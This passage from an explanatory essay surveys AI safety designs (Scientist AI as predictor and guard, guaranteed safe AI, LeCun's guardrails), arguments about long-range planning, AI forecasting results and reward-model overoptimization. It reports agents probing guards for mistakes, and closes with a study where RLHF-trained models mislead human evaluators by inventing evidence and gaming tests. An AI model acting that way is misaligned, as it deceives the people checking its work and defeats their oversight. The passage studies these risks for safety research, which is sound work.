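Bengio and his co-authors think an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could only output probabilities, and its training would give it no preference for one state of the world over another. In chess, for example, a program that only estimates who will win has no preference for either side, unlike a program that plays to win.

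Under this plan, the system could help people choose scientific experiments without acting as an agent. It would estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce the uncertainty between competing theories, and people would run the most informative ones after checking that they were safe.

Much of the data would be human writing, which contains mistakes and lies. A language model trained to continue text learns what people would write next, but Scientist AI would treat each text as something to explain. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data would record only that the society stated this in 2025. The system would assess separately whether the claim is true, and would probably judge it very unlikely because it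 fits badly with everything else.

This bears on ARC's problem of the two reporters. The system could give different probabilities to the statements "the diamond is in the vault" and "a viewer would say that the diamond is in the vault". Bengio and colleagues assume that training will attach the right meaning to the first statement, because a single fact about the world can explain many measurements and reports. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, since the system might still contain knowledge that it cannot put into words.

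A theory could also fit the data while containing hidden instructions that serve some goal. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the instructions would make the theory longer without helping it explain the data. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable at the outset. Bengio and colleagues still want more research on this danger.

### A guard for other AI systems

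Bengio thinks companies may build powerful agents anyway, so he also wants to use Scientist AI as a guard. The agent proposes an action, the guard estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a threshold.

Suppose that an agent runs a chemical reactor and that its owners accept at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident from any one action. The guard has two theories of how the reactor behaves when it gets hot, and gives them probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent. With invented figures, the estimates might be:

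| Proposed action | Chance of accident under the first theory (95%) | Under the second theory (5%) | Overall estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the temperature alone | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | Allow |
| Raise it by 5 degrees | 0.01% | 1% | 0.06% | Allow |
| Raise it by 20 degrees | 0.01% | 20% | 1.01% | Block |

Under the more probable theory, all three actions are equally safe, so a guard that relied on that theory alone would allow the last one. Scientist AI would handle vague rules similarly, by considering several plausible readings of a rule and estimating the chance that the action violates at least one of them.

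The guard has an advantage over the SmartVault's evaluator because it can use all the predictor's information, not just a picture. But Turner's objection still applies, since an agent that needs its plans approved has a reason to look for the guard's mistakes. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Under the 2025 proposal, the guard could also run for longer on difficult cases, and the threshold would be lower when its estimates are uncertain.

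The 2026 paper applies the same idea to the predictor's own answers. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it gives no answer:

> Added risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

The system withholds an answer if the risk added by giving it reaches a threshold. An accident that would probably happen anyway therefore does not count against the answer. The rule assumes that withholding the answer is safe, which may be false if a doctor urgently needs advice.

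Small risks can also build up. Suppose each answer adds 0.01 by this measure and 1,000 answers contribute to the same harm. If the effects add together, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers must also check the whole series of answers. A guard would have the same difficulty with the imaginary cancer company, whose purchases look harmless one at a time.

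### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People act on predictions, so even a system that only predicts can affect the world. Suppose that an AI publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. A low figure reassures customers, and a high one makes them withdraw their money. More than one forecast could then be correct:

| Published chance of failure | Actual chance once people have read it | Expected squared error |
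|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.02 |

The last column gives the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. The forecast that saves the bank and the one that ruins it score equally well, and both score better than the one that leaves its fate uncertain. If developers released many predictors and kept those whose forecasts turned out most accurate, they could end up selecting predictors that steer the world toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

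One solution in the 2025 proposal is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody read its forecast, for example because a computer deleted it at once. The AI then gains nothing by influencing readers. However, the forecast may be wrong in the real world, where people do read it. Also, if the imagined situation contradicts information the system already has, the conditional probability is undefined, so any answer counts as correct.

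The 2026 paper keeps the real question but treats publishing a forecast as an action with effects of its own. If q is the published probability, the system looks for a value that satisfies:

> q = P(the bank fails | the system publishes q)

All three forecasts in the table do. Ordinary software outside the predictor then chooses among them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm, here 2 per cent. The whole system does then choose by predicted consequences, but it does so openly, and the predictor has no part in the choice.

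The predictor must learn from a fixed set of past data. Developers may not reward or select it for the effects of its answers, so they may not choose between versions by comparing the errors each makes after release. They may add later events, as ordinary records, to the data for a new training run.

A company could find this rule hard to follow, because its customers will notice which version's forecasts came true and its managers will want to keep that version. MONA's overseers face the same difficulty.

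### What the safety theorem shows

Bengio and colleagues also formally define what it means for a predictor not to favour one future over another. Roughly, if two futures are mirror images of each other and the past gives no reason to expect one over the other, the predictor must treat them alike. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, with probabilities that depend on the published forecast. A predictor that satisfies the condition cannot drive the number towards +5 from both above and below, because it would have to drive it equally strongly towards −5. It could still drive the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition rules out many kinds of steering but not all.

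Training might also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper puts a limit on the probability of this at every stage of training:

> P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If predictors are grouped before training by how they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

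The authors expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, the harm occurs only if a guard for a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

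The enormous number in the example comes from assuming that errors are independent, which the theorem does not require. A predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless might make thousands of the errors for that one reason. Nobody can directly calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find many would not prove it.

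### Adding the search back

A short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The program would generate plans, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the most promising. It could then feed the results back to the predictor and repeat. Such a system chooses plans by their predicted consequences. People who use a predictor to choose their own plans, as with the tool Karnofsky described in 2012, do the same thing more slowly.

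The rebuilt system need not be as bad as the SmartVault. Suppose the predictor's answers are honest and the program scores each plan by how likely the real diamond is to stay in the vault, not by what the camera will show. The plan that usually swaps the stone for a copy would then score only 0.3, and locking the door could easily beat it. But the search would still have the Outcome Pump's fault, because it would protect the diamond and ignore everything the score left out.

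Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their technical reply is to use another copy of Scientist AI as a guard that checks questions and answers and refuses those that are too risky. The guard works only while somebody keeps it switched on, so they also call for security around the system, regulation and international treaties, and say that technical measures alone will not be enough. Whether companies would resist commercial pressure to remove the guard is a separate question.

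The 2026 paper allows agents more explicitly. Any searching or acting happens in separate code that people can audit, with the predictor as a guard. This makes the search easier to see, but the safety theorem covers only the predictor. The paper leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World put its initial funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* put it at $40 million. Canada has since committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany has announced €100 million, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

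LawZero plans to start by adapting existing language models to serve as guards. Later it would train a predictor from scratch, so that the predictor would not inherit goals from the human writing that language models imitate. Bengio told reporters that he wanted to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems.

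In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced the paper with the safety theorem. That paper is entirely theoretical. It lists requirements for a method of turning raw text into records of who claimed what, but it doesn't provide a finished method. Late in 2026, Be Giant still described the system as under development. Nobody has yet shown that a predictor trained this way would be as capable as the agents it is supposed to guard against.

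### Proof in place of understanding

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a name for several approaches that would let an AI make plans people cannot follow. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which David Dalrymple wrote with Bengio and others, describes three parts that these approaches share. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states the property the system must have. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system has this property in the modelled world. The guarantee can be a strict proof or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure.

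A drug pump makes a simple example. Suppose that half the drug in a patient's blood disappears every hour and the pump then adds a dose:

> Level next hour = 0.5 × level now + dose

The specification is that the level must never exceed 10. If the level is at most 10 and the dose is at most 5, the next level is at most 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10. The same reasoning applies every hour, so a patient who starts at or below 10 will stay at or below 10. An AI can therefore choose the doses by any method, and nobody needs to know why it chose a particular dose, as long as none exceeds 5.

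People could spend years examining one world model and one specification, then use them to verify millions of plans. This could be a great advantage over checking plans one by one.

But the proof, though correct, applies only to patients who fit the equation. If a patient doesn't fit it because damaged kidneys leave 70 per cent of the drug in the body after each hour, repeated doses of 5 will bring the level close to 16.7.

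Dalrymple and his co-authors want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. Engineers could allow for patients who keep as much as 80 per cent of the drug. The largest safe dose would then be 2, since 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. But an ordinary patient's level would settle at 4 or lower, which might be too low to do any good. A more cautious model makes the guarantee hold for more patients but reduces performance.

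The model only has to describe as much of the world as the specification requires. This makes the approach more promising for pumps and perhaps for power stations. For a plan to cure cancer or run a company, the model would have to cover what doctors, competitors and governments will do. An AI could help write such a model, but if it were too complicated for people to check, they would have to trust the model instead of the plan.

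Guaranteed safe AI is still a research programme. The British research agency ARIA began funding work on it in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led.

### LeCun's constrained planner

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and led AI research at Meta for many years, would build the safety rules into the planner. He described the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. One part of the system estimates the present state of the world, another predicts the states that a series of actions would lead to, and a third gives each predicted state a cost. The planner looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. Some costs depend on the task, while others are fixed and training cannot change them. LeCun later called the fixed safety rules *guardrails*. With strict limits, the rule is:

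> Choose the plan with the lowest task cost among those whose predicted states all satisfy the guardrails.

This is close to the SmartVault's selection rule with constraints added, so the kind of planner that worries ARC is the one LeCun recommends as safer. He compares it with language models, which produce an answer piece by piece and don't have to work out its consequences first. Developers train them to behave well on many examples, but an unusual prompt can get around that training. A planner with strict guardrails would reject any plan it predicted would break them, whatever the user asked for.

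A strict limit differs from a penalty, which other gains can outweigh. Suppose a kitchen robot loses 5 points for moving a knife quickly near a person but gains 8 for finishing sooner. The robot will move the knife quickly. A strict limit would rule out that movement however much time it saved.

Even a strict limit on predicted states is only as reliable as the predictions. A planner with a rule against injuring people can still choose a plan that injures someone if it fails to predict the injury. The more plans it considers, the more chances it has to find one like this. The robot from NVIDIA and Stanford made a small error of this kind when it failed to predict that its gripper would slip.

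Limits on the actions themselves are more dependable. Meta's robot arm, which plans in much the way LeCun proposes, has a cap on the length of each movement that holds even when the arm's predictions are wrong. But the arm can still knock over a glass with a movement shorter than the cap.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which develops world models. His general claim about safety is hard to test on robots as simple as that arm.

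### Saying what counts as harm

A drug level is a number, so the pump's specification is easy to write. "Do not injure anyone" is much harder to specify for a planner whose predicted states are long arrays of numbers, because somebody must say which arrays represent an injured person. Developers could train a network to recognise them from human-labelled examples. The guardrail would then be a learned evaluator, and a strong search might find its mistakes, as it could in the SmartVault. Verifying that the diamond is still in the vault raises the same problem. If the world model represents only camera images, even the strongest proof could guarantee only that the camera will show a diamond.

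Scientist AI lets people describe the harm in ordinary language and considers several interpretations of their description. But Bengio and colleagues say that choosing a description that could withstand a determined search would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They also judge danger by what an ideal reasoner could infer from the training data, so their guarantee does not cover hazards that cannot be inferred from that data.

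They think an imperfect description is good enough for their purpose because it affects only the guard and their analysis, and the predictor's training does not reward finding gaps in it. This reply is reasonable for a predictor that only answers questions, but weaker once an agent submits plans to the guard, because the agent may be searching for those gaps.

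## The view that long-range planning brings too little advantage to matter

ARC's dilemma matters only if choosing plans by their predicted consequences works much better than the alternatives. Some researchers doubt this for plans that reach years ahead. They think the world is too unpredictable for even a very intelligent planner to gain much from planning that far ahead. If they are right, people would lose little by not building one.

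The computer scientists Barak and Edelman develop this view at length in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI that plans years ahead. But they doubt that this AI would have much of an advantage over the people it would have to compete with, who would have powerful AI tools of their own.

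Proponents of this view have in mind tools with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, where people can judge the finished work on its own merits. Raising a company's value over the next ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess a strategy for it until the company has tried it.

### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI systems run the other entirely. In the first firm, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive can understand why. In the second, the AI chief executive might follow a strategy that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen. The board would have to follow the strategy blindly until it produced results.

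Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, or that such strategies work outside games. They compare business and politics to the weather. Complex weather models do far better than simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts until a simple rule of thumb does just as well.

Barak and Edelman also cite army test scores of Swedish men. Those who became doctors averaged 7.4 on a cognitive scale, compared with 6.7 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees and 6.2 for mayors. The company heads earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. The scores are weak evidence about AI, since they cover only the range of human ability and firms may choose their leaders for other reasons.

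Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion by asking what kinds of AI people would find useful. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. For example, one service might propose drug molecules and another predict which are poisonous, while people decide what to test. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he called agents useful products of this technology but not central to it. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* restates the model and includes AI research among the services, so even rapid progress in AI would not require a single system with a long-range plan.

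Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), apply the unpredictability argument to forecasting. They think forecasts of many social events have a high *irreducible error*, which no forecaster can remove because the events are partly random, and that people's forecasts are already close to this limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

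### How errors build up in a long plan

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step goes as predicted with probability p, and the plan fails if any step goes wrong. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each step goes as predicted | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, a plan of 50 steps fails about 92 per cent of the time. Barak and Edelman see a similar obstacle in training. If an AI gets its reward only after 50 actions and each action has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about 8 per cent of its attempts will reach the reward. The AI therefore has few successes to learn from, and outside games, developers can't reset the world and try again.

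However, the table also shows that raising the reliability of each step from 95 to 99 per cent, as a better predictor might, makes a 50-step plan nearly eight times as likely to succeed. The sceptics must therefore also claim that more intelligence would not make the steps much more reliable, because the steps depend on accidents, elections and the decisions of strangers.

### What replanning changes

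The calculation assumes that one surprise ruins the whole plan, but most planners can respond to surprises. Meta's robot arm plans again after every movement, and a company that loses a supplier can find another.

Suppose the planner notices when a step fails and can retry it once, again with a 95 per cent chance of success. A step then fails for good only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The last column below assumes that half of all first failures are final, as when a competitor patents the product first.

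| Steps | No replanning | A second try at every failed step | A second try after half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 59% |
| 50 | 8% | 88% | 26% |

Long projects can succeed in an unpredictable world if the planner replans along the way and most mistakes are reversible. But people using tools that plan only a short way ahead can replan too. A planner that revises its plan after every step also gains little from having worked out step 40 in advance, which fits Christiano's expectation that large projects will grow out of small tasks with quick feedback.

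A planner that cannot foresee step 40 of a plan can still prepare for it by gathering money, allies and information, which will be useful whatever happens. Unpredictability is therefore a poor answer to Yudkowsky's claim that most effective plans involve acquiring resources, and if anything it gives a planner more reason to acquire them.

### How well AI forecasts events

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting is easier to test than a claim about future chief executives. One test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company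 Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

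ForecastBench has given AI systems current market prices along with some questions, so a system can do well by copying the market, which already combines the opinions of many people. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had, by 11 August, scored worse than the prices they received. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none had beaten the prices, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

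Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests on new questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won its seasonal cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the forecasts reached only four months ahead.

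Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's scores, where zero means a tie and a negative number means that the Pros did better:

| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
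| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the Pros were really better, though four of the ten Pros each beat every AI system. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could surpass the Pros by mid-2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, treats this prediction as false or soon to be proved false. So far AI has roughly caught up with trained forecasters. If people are already close to the limit, the AI team's scores relative to theirs should now level off near zero. If the AI team instead wins by a wide margin, more can be predicted than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

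Long-range planning depends more on how far ahead a forecaster can see than on who wins a four-month contest. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore extend the useful range of a forecast considerably, at least within a year. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over AI on questions that take years to resolve, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

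More capable models are not always better forecasters. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on series that grow faster than a straight line and may suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial markets do. The more capable models gave worse estimates of the range of possible outcomes.

Developers can try to improve forecasts with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers they already know. One possible reward is 1 minus the squared error. A model that gives an event an 80 per cent chance then earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if it happens and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Developers can train on thousands of old questions without waiting for new events, but the model may have already seen the answers or may find them in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as a reason to distrust papers that claim AI beats superforecasters on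 old questions.

### Forecasting the effect of an action

ForecastBench's main questions and the Metaculus contests measure how well someone predicts what will happen. A planner has to predict what would happen *if it acted*, and it can be good at one kind of prediction and bad at the other.

Suppose that an ice-cream shop charges £2 on cold days, when it sells 100 cones, and £3 on hot days, when it sells 200. A forecaster who knows only the price can predict sales perfectly. But if the owner asks what would happen if she charged £3 on a cold day, the forecaster would say 200, although the higher price would actually put customers off. Statisticians distinguish the two questions like this:

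P(sales | price = £3) is the sales forecast after observing a price of £3, while P(sales | do(price = £3)) is the forecast if someone sets the price at £3 regardless of the weather.

*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) reports that models which forecast shop sales accurately did not necessarily predict the effect of a price change accurately. More data improved their estimates of that effect only when prices did not respond to demand. A model trained specifically for questions about cause and effect did no better than the forecasting models.

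Questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" come closer to what a planner needs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer may not show whether A causes B. For example, a weak economy may be more likely the year after the Democrats win an election, but only because voters had turned to them when the economy was already weak.

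Researchers can rerun a computer game, unlike an election, to check forecasts of an action's effects. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. The researchers copy a game, change one thing, such as the system of government, and compare a model's forecasts with what happens in the altered copy. In a small pilot, they told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that a government had become a republic. Its forecasts for that game were much worse than those it made without this information. Adding a condition that changed nothing had almost no effect on its accuracy, so the wording alone probably did not cause the decline. The pilot is too small to show much about AI in general.

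Companies already sell such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* claims that the company's AI can predict the effects of a decision much as a person would, provided that one person makes the decision, the AI knows the full context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to reverse. Under these conditions, a hidden event is less likely to influence both the decision and its result.

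Reinforcement learning on resolved questions does not remove the difficulty, because questions about what would have happened after a different decision never resolve. A planner can learn better by experimenting when that is possible, as the robot from NVIDIA and Stanford did with its slipping gripper. A shop can vary its prices at random for a month, and governments can experiment with some policies, though not with wars.

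### Small advantages and predictable fields

Even if nobody can predict very far ahead, a small advantage can be decisive for someone who uses it often enough. Suppose an AI makes independent yes-or-no decisions and has a 52 per cent chance of getting each one right, while its rivals do no better than chance. The probability that the AI gets more than half right is 62 per cent over 100 decisions, 89 per cent over 1,000 and more than 99.9 per cent over 10,000.

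Some forecasters have already made money this way. The Hindustan Times article reports that FutureSearch's AI had earned 6 per cent on $100,000 since June by betting on Kalshi, a prediction market. A developer at another forecasting company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what most AI traders earn.

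This works best when no single loss is ruinous and results arrive quickly. A trader can make thousands of such bets, but a company may decide only once whether to merge with its largest rival. Barak and Edelman could also accept the calculation, because they count picking shares for next week as a short-term task. An AI could become very powerful through such tasks without a ten-year strategy.

Engineering and software are also more predictable than politics. A program usually does the same thing when given the same input, and a developer can often test a change in seconds. Biology is mixed, because a laboratory can find out fairly quickly whether a protein folds as predicted, but a drug's effects on patients may take years to appear. Barak and Edelman accept that an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer who has no AI tools.

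One reader of the sceptics' argument objected that good engineers and scientists make long-range plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, and in the meantime it was not obvious that the outline would be useful. Another reader pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so the sceptics would have to rule out all of them. An argument about what is likely doesn't have to meet that standard, but the objection is fair if one is worried about the worst case, as ARC is.

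The SmartVault example poses another problem for the sceptics, because it shows that a plan can be incomprehensible without being long-range. Its 4,000 actuator movements might take only a few minutes, and an AI system might need only an afternoon to design a computer chip that nobody understands. Barak and Edelman agree with Christiano that checking work is usually easier than producing it, and conclude that even a very complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple checker. If that conclusion is wrong, developers could still have a strong incentive to use incomprehensible plans in engineering, even if planning ten years ahead brings little advantage.

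## Can people tell good plans from plans that only look good?

Christiano expects that people will be able to check most of an AI's work, whereas Yudkowsky thinks nobody could check a plan powerful enough to matter. Researchers can't test this disagreement directly on plans that nobody understands, but they can test parts of it on language models. Developers already train these models to produce answers that an evaluator likes, and for some tasks they can find out afterwards whether the answers were good.

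### Searching against an imperfect evaluator

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a learned evaluator like the SmartVault's.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model gets better at scoring well with its evaluator. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of the large model's comparisons. Then they selected answers for high proxy scores and checked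 how the large model scored them.

One way of selecting was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. This is plan search with answers in place of plans. The other was reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the system from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K. This is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new system gives, where π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer and π(y) the new one. For best-of-n, K = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of K, the gain R in true quality followed these curves:

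> Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
>
> Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The number α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how soon further selection does harm. With best-of-n, quality peaks when d = α/2β and is back where it started when d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 (both invented), the gains would be:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
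| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better. As with the vault's raters, ordinary mistakes cannot explain the fall.

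Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. If they split the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new proxy for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k, though the researchers did not test this.

Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the true scores. The SmartVault's owner has only the proxy, and so could not tell when to stop to avoid the fall. The experiment also left out any difference between what people rate highly and what they want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

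### How much can more human judgements help?

The 2022 experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, so its exact curves are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

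Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the result depends on the number of comparisons, M. They found that the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

> √min(ln M, K)

A developer can improve the answers up to a point by selecting harder, which raises K. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further selection, and continuing risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

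They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The square root of ln M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain each proxy achieved, compared with only about half for a straight line in M. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

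If the gain followed the rule exactly, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. Doubling the gain from there would take about 130 billion comparisons. People could hardly supply that many, so developers have a strong reason to use AI evaluators or tasks where a computer can check the answer.

The theory assumes that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve and that a developer uses the comparisons well. It gives an upper limit on what the comparisons can achieve, but it does not predict how bad the outcome would be if a search found a staged video that the evaluator rated above every honest one.

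Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer who has true preferences over outcomes and an agent that maximises a fixed approximation of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any such approximation leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons supply at most 300,000.

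A weak agent does little harm in this model. Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as before. If it acts at random, human reviewers will probably reject its code. Only a very competent agent could do great damage by pursuing the wrong score. Marklund and colleagues conclude that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and produce valuable results.

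This result supports ARC's worry about the SmartVault and the idea of avoiding the strongest searches. But the proof holds only under its conditions and for an objective that stays fixed. It doesn't cover developers who notice a bad result and change the objective, and the dispute is about whether they would notice in time.

### Do models learn to mislead people?

The evaluator in these experiments was a model, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained for the task and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests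 of their own.

The evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers from after the training, but those answers were hardly more correct.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers they accepted before training | After |
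|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators judged worse even though they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's program. The trained model's program was also harder to read. When answering questions, the trained models got better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently.

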